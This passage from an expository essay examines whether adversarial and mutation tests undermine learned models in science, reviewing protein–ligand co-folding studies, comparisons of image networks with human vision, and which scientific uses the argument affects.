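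- Packing turns each into phenylalanine, a bulky, water-repelling residue that should fill the pocket.
- Inversion turns each into a residue of very different size and polarity. For example, a large, charged lysine becomes a tiny glycine, and a small alanine becomes a large tryptophan.

With the original protein, all four models placed ATP in roughly the correct place, with errors between 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 and 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. After removal, all four kept ATP in the same arrangement. After packing, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted ATP but still favoured the old site, while the other two left it entirely inside that site. After inversion, the models again put ATP in the original pocket. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

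The training data for all the models included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was absent from the training data, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor in a pocket lined by seven residues. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept the inhibitor close to its original position through all three mutations. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

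A referee called an early draft "at best a compilation of two case studies", and the researchers responded by running AlphaFold 3 on CASF-2016, a set of 285 protein–ligand complexes. After each mutation, more than half of the ligands that the model had placed correctly stayed in place. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, the ligand was within 2 Å of its original position in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the mutation, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins. The mutations made the original pose less common, but it still appeared 54% to 67% as often as before.

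Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while leaving the protein unchanged. They replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. By the last and most extreme version, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 had partly moved the ligand out, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom had barely moved it. In a test on another protein, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. Chai-1, which had barely moved the altered ATP, expelled the glucose at the first methyl group. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 responded most slowly.

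### What the referees disputed

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that developers built these models to predict structures for pairs that are known to bind. A co-folding model always gives the ligand a position and has no output for an unbound ligand, so its failure to recognise an artificial non-binder is "perhaps unsurprising". Masters and colleagues replied with the analysis of confidence scores, and their article adds that the models could have put the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface. The objection does weaken the case, because the models could not give the right answer, which was that the ligand doesn't bind. But overlapping atoms are still errors, because they are wrong in any predicted structure, whether or not the pair binds.

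Another referee suggested that the models fail because replacing 11 residues out of about 300 hardly changes which related proteins a database search finds, so the alignment the model receives is almost the same as before. The researchers answered that evolution leaves no such record for small molecules, and that Chai-1 showed the same fault without using alignments. Their article nevertheless gives much the same explanation for most of the models. In Duhem's terms, this explanation shifts some of the blame from the trained function to the preprocessing that supplies its input. That matters more to a developer who wants to repair the model than to a chemist, who uses the whole procedure and gets the same wrong structure either way.

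The same referee objected that AlphaFold 3's confidence had fallen from above 90 for the original complexes to below 90 for the altered ones, and thought it meaningless to criticise the physics of structures that the model's confidence scores marked as unreliable. Masters and colleagues replied that about 80% of the CASF-2016 predictions were correct, but fewer than 5% had an average ligand confidence above 90. A user who followed the referee's rule would discard nearly all the correct predictions. A threshold of 80 is more practical, but many ligands in ruined pockets still scored above it.

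The most important objection was that nobody had shown that the mutations abolish binding. The researchers conceded that they had no experimental data. They relied instead on long physics-based simulations of the forces between atoms, in which the ligand could repeatedly enter and leave the pocket. The table gives the share of simulated time that ATP spent bound to CDK2. It also gives the results of a quicker check with Smina, a docking program that used a simple physical scoring formula to search the whole predicted protein for the best position for ATP.

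| CDK2 pocket | Share of time bound in simulation | Distance of Smina's position from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 2.7 Å |
| Removal | 0.42 | 2.6 Å |
| Packing | 0.00 | 2.3 Å |
| Inversion | 0.00 | 9.4 Å |

The simulations support the researchers on packing and inversion, but not on removal. After removal, ATP still touches the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its entry, so it stays bound about two-thirds as often as in the original. The models that left it there were arguably right, and the removal test is poor evidence of excessive invariance. Glucose with one methyl group also mostly stayed bound in simulation, 81% of the time compared with 91% for ordinary glucose, so Chai-1's immediate response, which the article presents as the expected one, was probably too strong. With two methyl groups, the figure dropped to 6%. No one has run such simulations for the 285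 complexes, and some of those ligands may really have stayed bound.

Another check was circular. The referee had asked whether the mutations might destroy the protein's fold, so the researchers used AlphaFold 3 to predict the structures of the altered CASF-2016 proteins without their ligands. In 95% of them, the predicted structure stayed within 1.5 Å of the original. But if AlphaFold 3 ignores destructive mutations, its predictions can't show whether a protein still folds. If a protein did unfold, it would have no binding pocket, and the model's prediction would be even more wrong.

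Smina, the physics-based alternative to the learned models, returned ATP to near its original position after both removal and packing, if 2.7 Å, its result with the unaltered protein, counts as near. Masters and colleagues concluded that quick docking is too crude to tell altered complexes from unaltered ones. But Smina was given structures that a co-folding model had built around the ligand, and if that model had left an ATP-shaped cavity, Smina would naturally find it. The results could therefore support the claim that the learned models did no worse than Smina, but they don't show that docking would make the same mistake with a correct structure of the packed protein, which nobody has.

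### Mutating two-fifths of a protein

*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, a 2026 study, tested how AlphaFold 3 responds to damage across the whole protein, without a ligand. In 200 proteins, the predicted structures stayed the same after mutations to as many as 40% of the residues, including substitutions chosen to destabilise the fold. They also stayed the same after 10% of the residues were deleted.

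The 40% figure is less damning than it sounds. By the rule of thumb that Jha and colleagues used, two natural proteins that differ in 40% of their residues usually have nearly the same shape. But that rule describes natural proteins, and evolution has removed most of the changes that would have ruined the fold. A model trained on these proteins can learn that similar sequences have similar shapes without learning which substitutions ruin the fold. It would then pass Jha and colleagues' test on sequences that evolution might have produced and fail it on sequences that evolution would have eliminated.

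The strongest evidence comes from proteins that switch between two folds, because experiments have established what certain mutations do to them. AlphaFold 3 also predicted the old structure for these mutated proteins. They are small and have a single chain, so it should do best on them. Its highest-confidence structure was the most accurate one at most 35% of the time. Its confidence was higher when the training data contained a known structure close to the one it had to predict.

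ESMFold, which works from the sequence without an alignment, responded more to the mutations. That fits the referee's explanation, although *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, a preprint of the same study, acknowledges that it is an open question whether the structures are experimentally correct. RPI (2026), an American university, reports that its researcher Makhatadze likewise found fewer impossible structures from ESMFold and similar models than from AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold2. But dropping the alignment doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to the mutations that matter. *Adversarial Attacks on Protein Language Models* describes models trained on sequences as often insensitive to mutations that cause misfolding, while structure predictors such as AlphaFold2 can change their predictions greatly after a biologically insignificant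 mutation.

### From altered pockets to ordinary complexes

No cell contains CDK2 with 11 phenylalanines in its binding pocket, so premise 3 needs evidence that these failures have the same cause as the models' successes on real proteins.

The mutation experiments supply part of that evidence. If a model puts ATP in the right place both with and without the residues that hold it there, those residues can't be the whole basis of its prediction for the original protein. Something the mutations left unchanged, such as the rest of the sequence or the protein's family, was enough. In nature the family and the pocket almost always occur together, so no test on natural proteins would separate their effects, just as no test on the original survey would separate the giants from the ripples of camera A. The mutations did separate them, and under the packing and inversion mutations, the models' predictions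 often matched the family rather than the altered pocket.

The other part comes from unaltered complexes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the models' training cutoff. For each one, they found the most similar complex in the training data, scoring similarity by how much of the pocket the two shared and how far the ligands overlapped in shape and chemical features. The accuracy of all four models they tested (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix) rose steadily with similarity.

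To test whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues also ran a physics-based docking program on them, giving it the correct protein structure and the location of the pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training complexes, so the unfamiliar ones are not physically harder. The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex, with minor adjustments. On familiar complexes, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 by the 2 Å standard. The test was idealised, because finding the most similar complex required the right answer, but it shows how well a model could do by recall alone.

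The problem persists in two later versions of Boltz. Boltz-1x adds physical constraints during structure generation, which removes most of the overlapping atoms, but its accuracy still depends in the same way on similarity to the training data. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more experimental entries, which gave it more familiar complexes without making it noticeably better on unfamiliar ones. Removing the colliding atoms, the most embarrassing results in the mutation experiments, could therefore leave their cause in place.

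The models had not been trained on the MEK1 complex, but their training data very probably included pockets much like its own. MEK1's similarity score was 46 out of 100, which Masters and colleagues describe as low. But even complexes that scored between 30 and 40 shared, on average, over 80% of their pocket with the closest training example.

Premise 3 therefore holds for co-folding models in a limited form. The failures show that the models reach their correct answers largely by resemblance to known complexes, but not that those answers are wrong. Resemblance also doesn't explain all of the models' behaviour, because the mutations dislodged many of the ligands, and after inversion Boltz-1 and Chai-1 turned ATP so that it stacked against a newly added tryptophan, as real chemistry would favour.

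How much this affects ordinary inputs depends on how familiar they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model places 90% of ligands correctly in familiar complexes and 30% in unfamiliar ones. In PoseBusters, a widely used benchmark, 87% of complexes have a similarity above 50. If we count those as familiar, the model would score 82%. For a chemist whose complexes are half familiar and half unfamiliar, it would score 60%, and she couldn't learn that from the benchmark score.

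### Hundreds of new ligands in a known pocket

The best evidence for the models comes from Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had measured the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, and had not published them, so the models could not have trained on them. Among the 489 structures clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a physics-based docking program that used one fixed structure of the protein, placed 40%.

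This result would be very hard to explain if failure on a packed pocket discredited the whole model. AlphaFold 3's accuracy also didn't depend meaningfully on how closely a ligand resembled the nearest one in its training data. That seems to contradict the larger benchmark, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues found that such comparisons miss many cases in which chemically different ligands sit the same way in the same pocket. Up to 326 earlier Mac1 ligands from the same laboratories were public when training ended, and most of the new ones belong to four chemical families. A model could have learned from the earlier structures how ligands sit in this pocket and applied that to molecules it had never seen. That would be useful and more than rote recall, but it might not transfer to a pocket without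 earlier structures to learn from.

The study also found excessive invariance without any attack. Some ligands make Mac1 change shape. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these changes. In another 19, the protein's backbone had twisted. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, along with eight that had not occurred. Contacts between neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have caused some of the changes. Still, AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly in a protein of the wrong shape, as one would expect if the predicted position depended little on the details around the ligand.

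Kim and colleagues then tested whether the models can tell molecules that bind from molecules that don't, which is closer to what the mutation experiments tested. They used molecules that earlier teams had selected by docking and then tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table gives the probability that each score ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

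| Target | Molecules tested | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | DOCK3.7 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was a poor guide to which molecules bind for all three proteins. The altered-pocket result had suggested this, because a model that confidently places ATP where it can't bind is unlikely to identify real non-binders reliably. As the referee rightly noted, AlphaFold 3's developers did not design it for this purpose, but chemists can be tempted to use it that way. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting how strongly a ligand binds, did much better, so not all learned models share this weakness. The comparison somewhat favours DOCK3.7 because the earlier teams had used docking to choose most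 of the molecules, although they deliberately included some with mediocre and poor docking scores.

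## Neural networks as models of human vision

AlphaFold 3 is useful to a chemist if it correctly predicts how molecules bind, even if nothing in nature works the way the network does. Some neuroscientists go further with image classifiers and propose the network itself as a theory of how people and monkeys recognise objects. The network's target is then the visual system, and the right response to an altered picture is whatever response people give.

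When the target is human vision, premise 2 is unusually easy to test, because an experimenter can show people the altered picture and ask them what it is. The standard of success also changes, since a theory of human vision has to reproduce people's mistakes too. If a picture of a dog makes both a network and a person answer "cat", the network has misclassified the picture but correctly modelled the person's response. Buckner suggests that a network's surprising classification may sometimes be correct, but that doesn't help here if people classify the picture differently.

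### Predicting neurons

Primates recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes an influential experiment in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues tested networks on pictures of 64 computer-generated objects. The better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the firing of neurons in monkey IT. The researchers had optimised their networks' design for recognition, so the correlation suggested that the task leads brains and networks towards similar solutions.

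To test how well a network predicts a neuron's activity, researchers record the neuron's responses to many pictures. They fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activations to some of the responses, then measure how well the sum predicts the others. Deep networks do well on such tests. In 2018 Jonas Kubilius and colleagues called deep convolutional networks "the best class of candidate models" of the ventral stream.

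That claim is comparative, so it can be true even if every candidate is wrong. It also rests largely on performance on held-out data, the standard Hogg thinks is too weak for natural science.

### Bananas and crocodiles

Wichmann and Geirhos compared networks with people at core object recognition, the fast and seemingly effortless naming of what is in a picture. They concluded that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of it, partly because people don't seem to have adversarial examples.

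Wichmann and Geirhos strictly define an adversarial example as a tiny change that makes an arbitrary picture look like some other class. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses the class in advance. Such changes easily fool ResNet-50, a standard image network. It classified a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the alteration, even though no pixel changed by more than 1% of its range. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile. Nobody knows for certain, because an attacker can't compute gradients through a brain. They say they would love to be proved wrong, and ask for an experiment in which people look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

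Visual illusions don't refute the conjecture. Illusions and ambiguous drawings, such as the one that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, depend on a particular arrangement of shapes, whereas an adversarial attack works on almost any photograph.

They expect people to resist because people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change can't move an outline very far. In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, went by the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on their design. This is evidence for premise 3, because it suggests that the networks recognise ordinary elephants in a different way from people.

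Networks and people also make different mistakes. A 2021 study compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, in more than 85,000 trials. Some networks trained on very large datasets came close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it. But even for the best networks, agreement with people about which images were hard was only about half as high as agreement among people, a difference that average accuracy does not show.

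### Pictures that only the network recognises

Two mixtures of light can contain different wavelengths and still look the same colour. Vision scientists call stimuli that differ physically but can't be told apart metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They recorded the activity that a natural picture produced at one stage of a network, then used gradient descent to adjust random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. All later stages also responded the same way, so the network gave the adjusted noise the same label as the natural picture.

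If a network discards only information that people also discard, people should be able to recognise its metamers. The test therefore checks for excessive invariance rather than the excessive sensitivity that the crocodile attack exposes.

Feather and colleagues tested ten visual networks in two experiments, in which 22 and 21 people sorted pictures into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from the early stages of the networks, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance (6.25%) for those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks recognised these as reliably as the original photographs. People also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the two networks that then ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting the responses of neurons. Speech networks showed the same problem when twenty listeners tried to identify words from a list of 793 and did much worse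 on metamers from late stages.

Limited eyesight can't explain the result, because the metamers are plainly visible and look nothing like the originals. Labels don't seem to be the cause either, since networks trained without them, by matching different crops of the same photograph, produced equally unrecognisable metamers at their final stages. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers more recognisable.

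In two experiments with 20 participants each, adversarial training made late-stage metamers much easier to recognise (partial eta-squared above 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1), though they remained harder to recognise than natural pictures. Training with random changes of the same size did not produce this improvement.

Feather and colleagues found only a loose connection between a network's robustness and its similarity to human vision. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One had filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and the other reduced aliasing, the false patterns that can appear when software shrinks an image without blurring it first. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised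 the metamers of the network with less aliasing far more often. A network can therefore become harder to attack and still be insensitive to much that people notice. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 finding that even robust networks have oversized image classes.

How well a network predicted neural responses was also a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 visual networks, none of the correlations between the two was significant after correction for multiple tests. A network can predict neural responses well on a benchmark's images and still respond to a patch of noise as it does to a photograph of a dog.

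Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, and the ones they did recognise tended to be the ones that people recognised. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from peculiarities of each trained network. But perhaps every person also has metamers that nobody else would recognise. No one can compute a person's metamers in the same way, because that would require detailed access to the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that brains lack them. *MAME* proposes to explore metamers with feedback from human observers, which might eventually supply some direct evidence.

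### Guessing the network's answer

The case for continuity between people and networks began with pictures thought to be meaningless to humans. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants in total. Many of the pictures were fooling images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In most experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given each picture. In one, they instead said what the picture showed, and the results were similar.

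When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, 98% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% still did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks may rely on some of the same features.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these were percentages of participants rather than of answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing would produce one match on average, so a participant who matched the network twice and disagreed 46 times counted as agreeing with it. Half of those with exactly one match counted too. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people chose the network's answer.

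| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |

Both ways of counting are correct, but they measure different things. Nearly everyone had some idea of what the network would answer, yet none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on even half of the pictures. In one of these experiments, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. A few of the others looked like the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence.

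To find out what people were relying on, Dujmović and colleagues gave 200 participants ten of the pictures with four possible labels each. One picture, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a glowing orange curve. For half of the participants, the other three labels were things with a similar feature, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the "volcano" picture. These participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing (a standardised effect, Cohen's $d$, of 0.30). Participants whose other labels were random agreed with it 49.8% of the time ($d$ = 1.54). People had apparently used the orange curve to rule out unlikely answers. The network assigned over 99% confidence to "volcano" with a thousand labels available.

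Dujmović and colleagues also made images that looked like static, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance. Even when images fooled at least nine of ten networks, people did not agree with the networks if the alternative labels were well chosen. So people can detect some of the features a network uses, but those features rarely help them work out how the network labels the image.

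Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to *be* a dog, whereas a classifier has to choose a label and can't express the difference. They don't claim that people are fooled. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this to the eye, which may be unable to register such a faint pattern however the brain recognises objects. The error would then be in an assumption about the input, not in the theory of recognition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also fail after visible changes, such as to an object's colour or pose. In one study that Wichmann and Geirhos review, most networks' accuracy fell from between 70% and 80% to below 20% when familiar objects were shown from viewpoints chosen to be difficult, though people recognise the published examples at once.

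### Small shifts in people's choices

Attacks can be designed to take the human eye into account. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed attacks against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred each picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack could shift each colour value by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255. This change is noticeable, but someone with time to look wouldn't mistake a cat for a dog.

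Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tried each pattern upside down. This kept its strength and texture but almost completely removed its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. Their accuracy was lower than with the upside-down pattern in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one participant working on one pair of labels. In another test, neither of the labels people could choose was right. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the label the picture had been altered towards more often than expected by chance.

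Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), many of whom also worked on the 2018 study, report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down pattern ($d$ = 0.66). Their brief-exposure experiment has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 one, so this is probably the same data, not a replication. With unlimited time, people still made slightly more mistakes on cats and dogs (13.5% compared with 8.9%), though the pattern may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

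Wichmann and Geirhos consider these results interesting but don't accept them as adversarial examples for humans. People saw the pictures so briefly that they got only about 75% of the unaltered ones right, when guessing would give 50%, and the two labels were always closely related, such as cat and dog. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone would mistake bananas for a crocodile.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much fainter changes, between 2 and 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as an omelette. One copy had been altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other parts of the experiment, more like a truck. Because the answers changed with the question, people can't have been choosing only the more distorted copy. On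 average, they chose the copy altered toward the category they were asked about roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Two related experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, also found small shifts in the direction of the attack.

With the faintest changes to the pictures, people made the choice that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, while a network not used to compute the attack did so on 85.3%. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the effect on the network was about 18 times as large. One person would have to make about 2,500 choices for a rate of 52% to be two standard errors above chance. These people weren't mistaking the pictures for cats, and people asked simply to name what single pictures showed made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

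These experiments still rule out the idea that human vision ignores the patterns. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns can predict the label, and people seem to be slightly sensitive to some of them. On premise 2, the network often gets the direction of the human response right but greatly exaggerates its size. Getting the direction right is a merit in a theory of vision, but a theory also has to explain why people still see an omelette.

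The shared sensitivity is also weak evidence that people and networks share similar mechanisms. Veerabadran and colleagues made attacks with convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, and with self-attention networks, which engineers adapted from language processing. Both kinds of attack shifted people's choices. When 396 people compared the two kinds directly, they tended to say that those from self-attention networks looked more like the target class ($d$ = 0.91). The researchers infer that people and networks respond alike because both are sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images, rather than because a network's architecture resembles the brain's.

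### Attacks on single neurons

Experiments on monkeys give some reason to doubt that the brain is robust where networks are fragile. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo and colleagues found small image changes that altered the responses of neurons at the sites they studied in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Their results suggest that such changes exist for every site in IT and close to any starting image. Individual units in adversarially trained networks were more robust than the neurons.

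Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust although its parts are not. One possible explanation is that the brain combines the responses of many neurons. If a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons that normally fire equally, doubling the activity of one of them raises the average by only 0.1%. An attack on a network's answer, by contrast, coordinates changes in all the units that contribute to it. Guo and colleagues raise another possibility, that primate behaviour is less robust than it looks and nobody has yet attacked it in the right way. If so, the crocodile conjecture could be false.

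The result also means that more robustness doesn't always make a better model. A model of individual IT neurons needs units as sensitive as the neurons, and adversarial training can make units less sensitive than that. A model of what people say they see needs a more stable output than ordinary networks have. A model of both would have to combine fairly sensitive units into a robust decision.

### Which claim the mismatch refutes

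The experiments refute particular networks as complete accounts of how people recognise objects. AlexNet and ResNet-50, trained in the usual way, respond strongly to changes that hardly affect people and treat noise as equivalent to a photograph. In both cases experimenters asked people for their responses, so someone defending the networks has few other assumptions to blame. Vision scientists also took AlexNet seriously. Wichmann and Geirhos counted 13 abstracts that mentioned it at a 2022 vision-science conference, compared with five that mentioned transformers, a much newer kind of network.

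Feather and colleagues write that a model that fails their test "is ruled out as a description of human perception", but they add that the brain may still contain the features the model uses. They give an example from hearing, where there is good evidence that people use the properties of a sound averaged over time, although people can't recognise speech in a metamer that preserves only those averages.

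The evidence against the usual training methods is strong but less conclusive. Late-stage metamers were unrecognisable whether or not the networks had learned from labels, and five networks trained on larger collections of pictures also failed, so more pictures of the same kind don't seem to be enough. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest other causes, including training on still photographs for a single task and the lack of feedback connections, which are common in the visual cortex. Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that feedback is essential, because a deep enough network without feedback can compute anything that a network with feedback computes in a finite time.

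The failure of particular networks doesn't refute deep networks as a class, because in principle a deep network can represent any relation between pictures and answers, including the one that describes human vision. For the same reason, calling the visual system a deep network predicts almost nothing about what people will see. To make the theory testable, neuroscientists have to specify which architecture the brain resembles, what it learns from and how it learns.

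## Which scientific uses the argument applies to

Most learned models in science have more modest uses than serving as a theory of human vision. A particle physicist may need one only to decide which collisions to record, and a cosmologist only to subtract the glow of the Milky Way from a map. Premise 4, that the scientific use needs a model that represents its target, is true of only some of these uses.

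### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that scientists should judge a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose, not by how accurately or completely it represents its target overall. Adequacy depends on how well the model matches its target, but also on who is using it, by what method and in what circumstances. A simulation that takes three days to run is inadequate for forecasting tomorrow's weather, even if its physics is accurate.

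Under this standard, whether a model represents its target is a separate question for each use. Each use needs the model to respond correctly to some changes in the input, but not to all of them. A clockmaker needs a pendulum formula that responds correctly to changes in length, but can ignore what it predicts for a swing of 90 degrees. An attack counts against a use if it finds a wrong response to a change that matters for that use, or gives a reason to expect one.

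Judging a model only on the inputs its purpose covers can excuse too much. A scientist whose model fails could always say afterwards that her purpose never included that input, so she has to state the purpose before the test. Even then, some purposes cover inputs that nobody can list. An astronomer searching a survey for new kinds of star can't say beforehand what their spectra will look like, so she can't confine the model to inputs like the ones she tested it on.

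### Seven jobs for a learned model

Hogg and Villar survey the uses of machine learning in science, and their survey includes most of the jobs in this table.

| Use | What the model has to get right | What a successful attack would show | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a simulation | How the simulation's output changes across the inputs the analysis will visit | An input where the emulator may depart from the simulation | Running the simulation at that input |
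| Labelling a large catalogue | Individual labels, and averages too if people will study populations | Some labels may depend on irrelevant patterns | Careful measurements of a random subset |
| Inferring physical parameters | The parameters' effect on the data, and the size of the uncertainty | A small systematic error could shift the result | A second method, or simulations from different code |
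| Explaining a mechanism | How the target responds to changes, including untried ones | The proposed mechanism is wrong or incomplete | Experiments that change the target |
| Selecting events in real time | A known share of the wanted events | The share may be lower than expected | A random sample recorded regardless of the model |
| Proposing candidates for experiment | More successes than other ways of choosing | Some high scores are worthless | The experiment itself |
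| Modelling backgrounds or instruments | The unwanted part of the data, without absorbing the wanted part | The model could hide or imitate a signal | Adding artificial signals of known strength |

Premise 4 is true of explanation almost by definition. Anyone who says a network has learned how cells divide is making a claim about what would happen if the cells or their surroundings were different. If the network responds wrongly to such a change, that counts directly against the claim.

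The premise is false when a model only proposes candidates for experiments to test. Suppose that 1,000 of a million molecules bind to a protein, and that a model flags 90% of those along with 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged molecules bind, but a chemist who tests 100 of them can expect to find about eight that do, while 100 molecules chosen at random would usually include none. Attacks still matter if she uses the model to design a molecule. Altering a molecule step by step to raise its score is what an attacker does, and the result may score well only because of the model's errors, which the experiment will reveal at some expense.

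Real-time selection needs a model whose mistakes scientists can work out later. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider have a tiny fraction of a second to decide whether to save a collision, and Hogg and Villar estimate that the Rubin Observatory's sky survey yields about 100,000 potentially interesting events a night. They insist that scientists keep an exact copy of the classifier, so that they can later run it on simulated events and calculate what it missed. If it keeps 80% of the wanted events in the simulation and has recorded 8,000 real ones, scientists can infer that about 10,000 occurred. This estimate will be wrong if the classifier responds to some difference between simulated and real events. If it keeps only 70% of the real ones, it will record 7,000, and scientists will infer that 8,750 occurred. An adversarial attack that changes the data only within the detector's measurement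 errors can suggest how large such a mistake might be.

Modelling backgrounds is one of the uses that Hogg and Villar like best. To study the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, cosmologists have to remove the emission from the Milky Way and other galaxies. They need to know how much to remove, but they don't need to know what the emission means physically. A very flexible background model can even make a causal claim more conservative, because an effect that such a model can't account for is harder to dismiss. This flexibility helps guard against falsely claiming an effect, but not against falsely claiming that there is none, because the model may have absorbed a real signal. If a cosmologist adds an artificial signal of 100 units and recovers only 70, the model is absorbing part of the signal.

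Inferring physical parameters is an intermediate case. A cosmologist can estimate the density of matter from a map using a network that contains no theory of gravity, but the network must respond correctly to that density and not to faults in the detector. Horowitz and Melchior's attack used a systematic error to make their network fail in this way, so it counts against this use unless the cosmologist can rule out errors of that form.

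Adversarial vulnerability doesn't undermine another use on the list, which is showing that data contain information about a target. If a regression predicts the ages of new stars from their spectra better than chance, then the spectra contain information about age, however the regression works. That information may still come from the observing schedule rather than the stars, as it did with the ripples from camera A.

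### Emulators and the two experiments

In many fields the theory is a simulation, and comparing it with data takes enormous numbers of runs. Hogg and Villar say that current cosmology experiments could easily use up the entire scientific computing capacity of the United States. An emulator trained on a limited number of runs can predict the results of further runs with a small fraction of the computation.

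They warn that emulators create confirmation bias. Suppose two hypothetical experiments are so large that analysing them is only practical with an emulator. Experiment A finds the expected cosmological parameters, while Experiment B finds something very surprising about neutrino masses that conflicts with other measurements. A slight error in the emulator could have produced B's result, so there is a strong case for repeating B's analysis with the full simulation. The case for repeating A's is far weaker, even though its emulator could be just as wrong.

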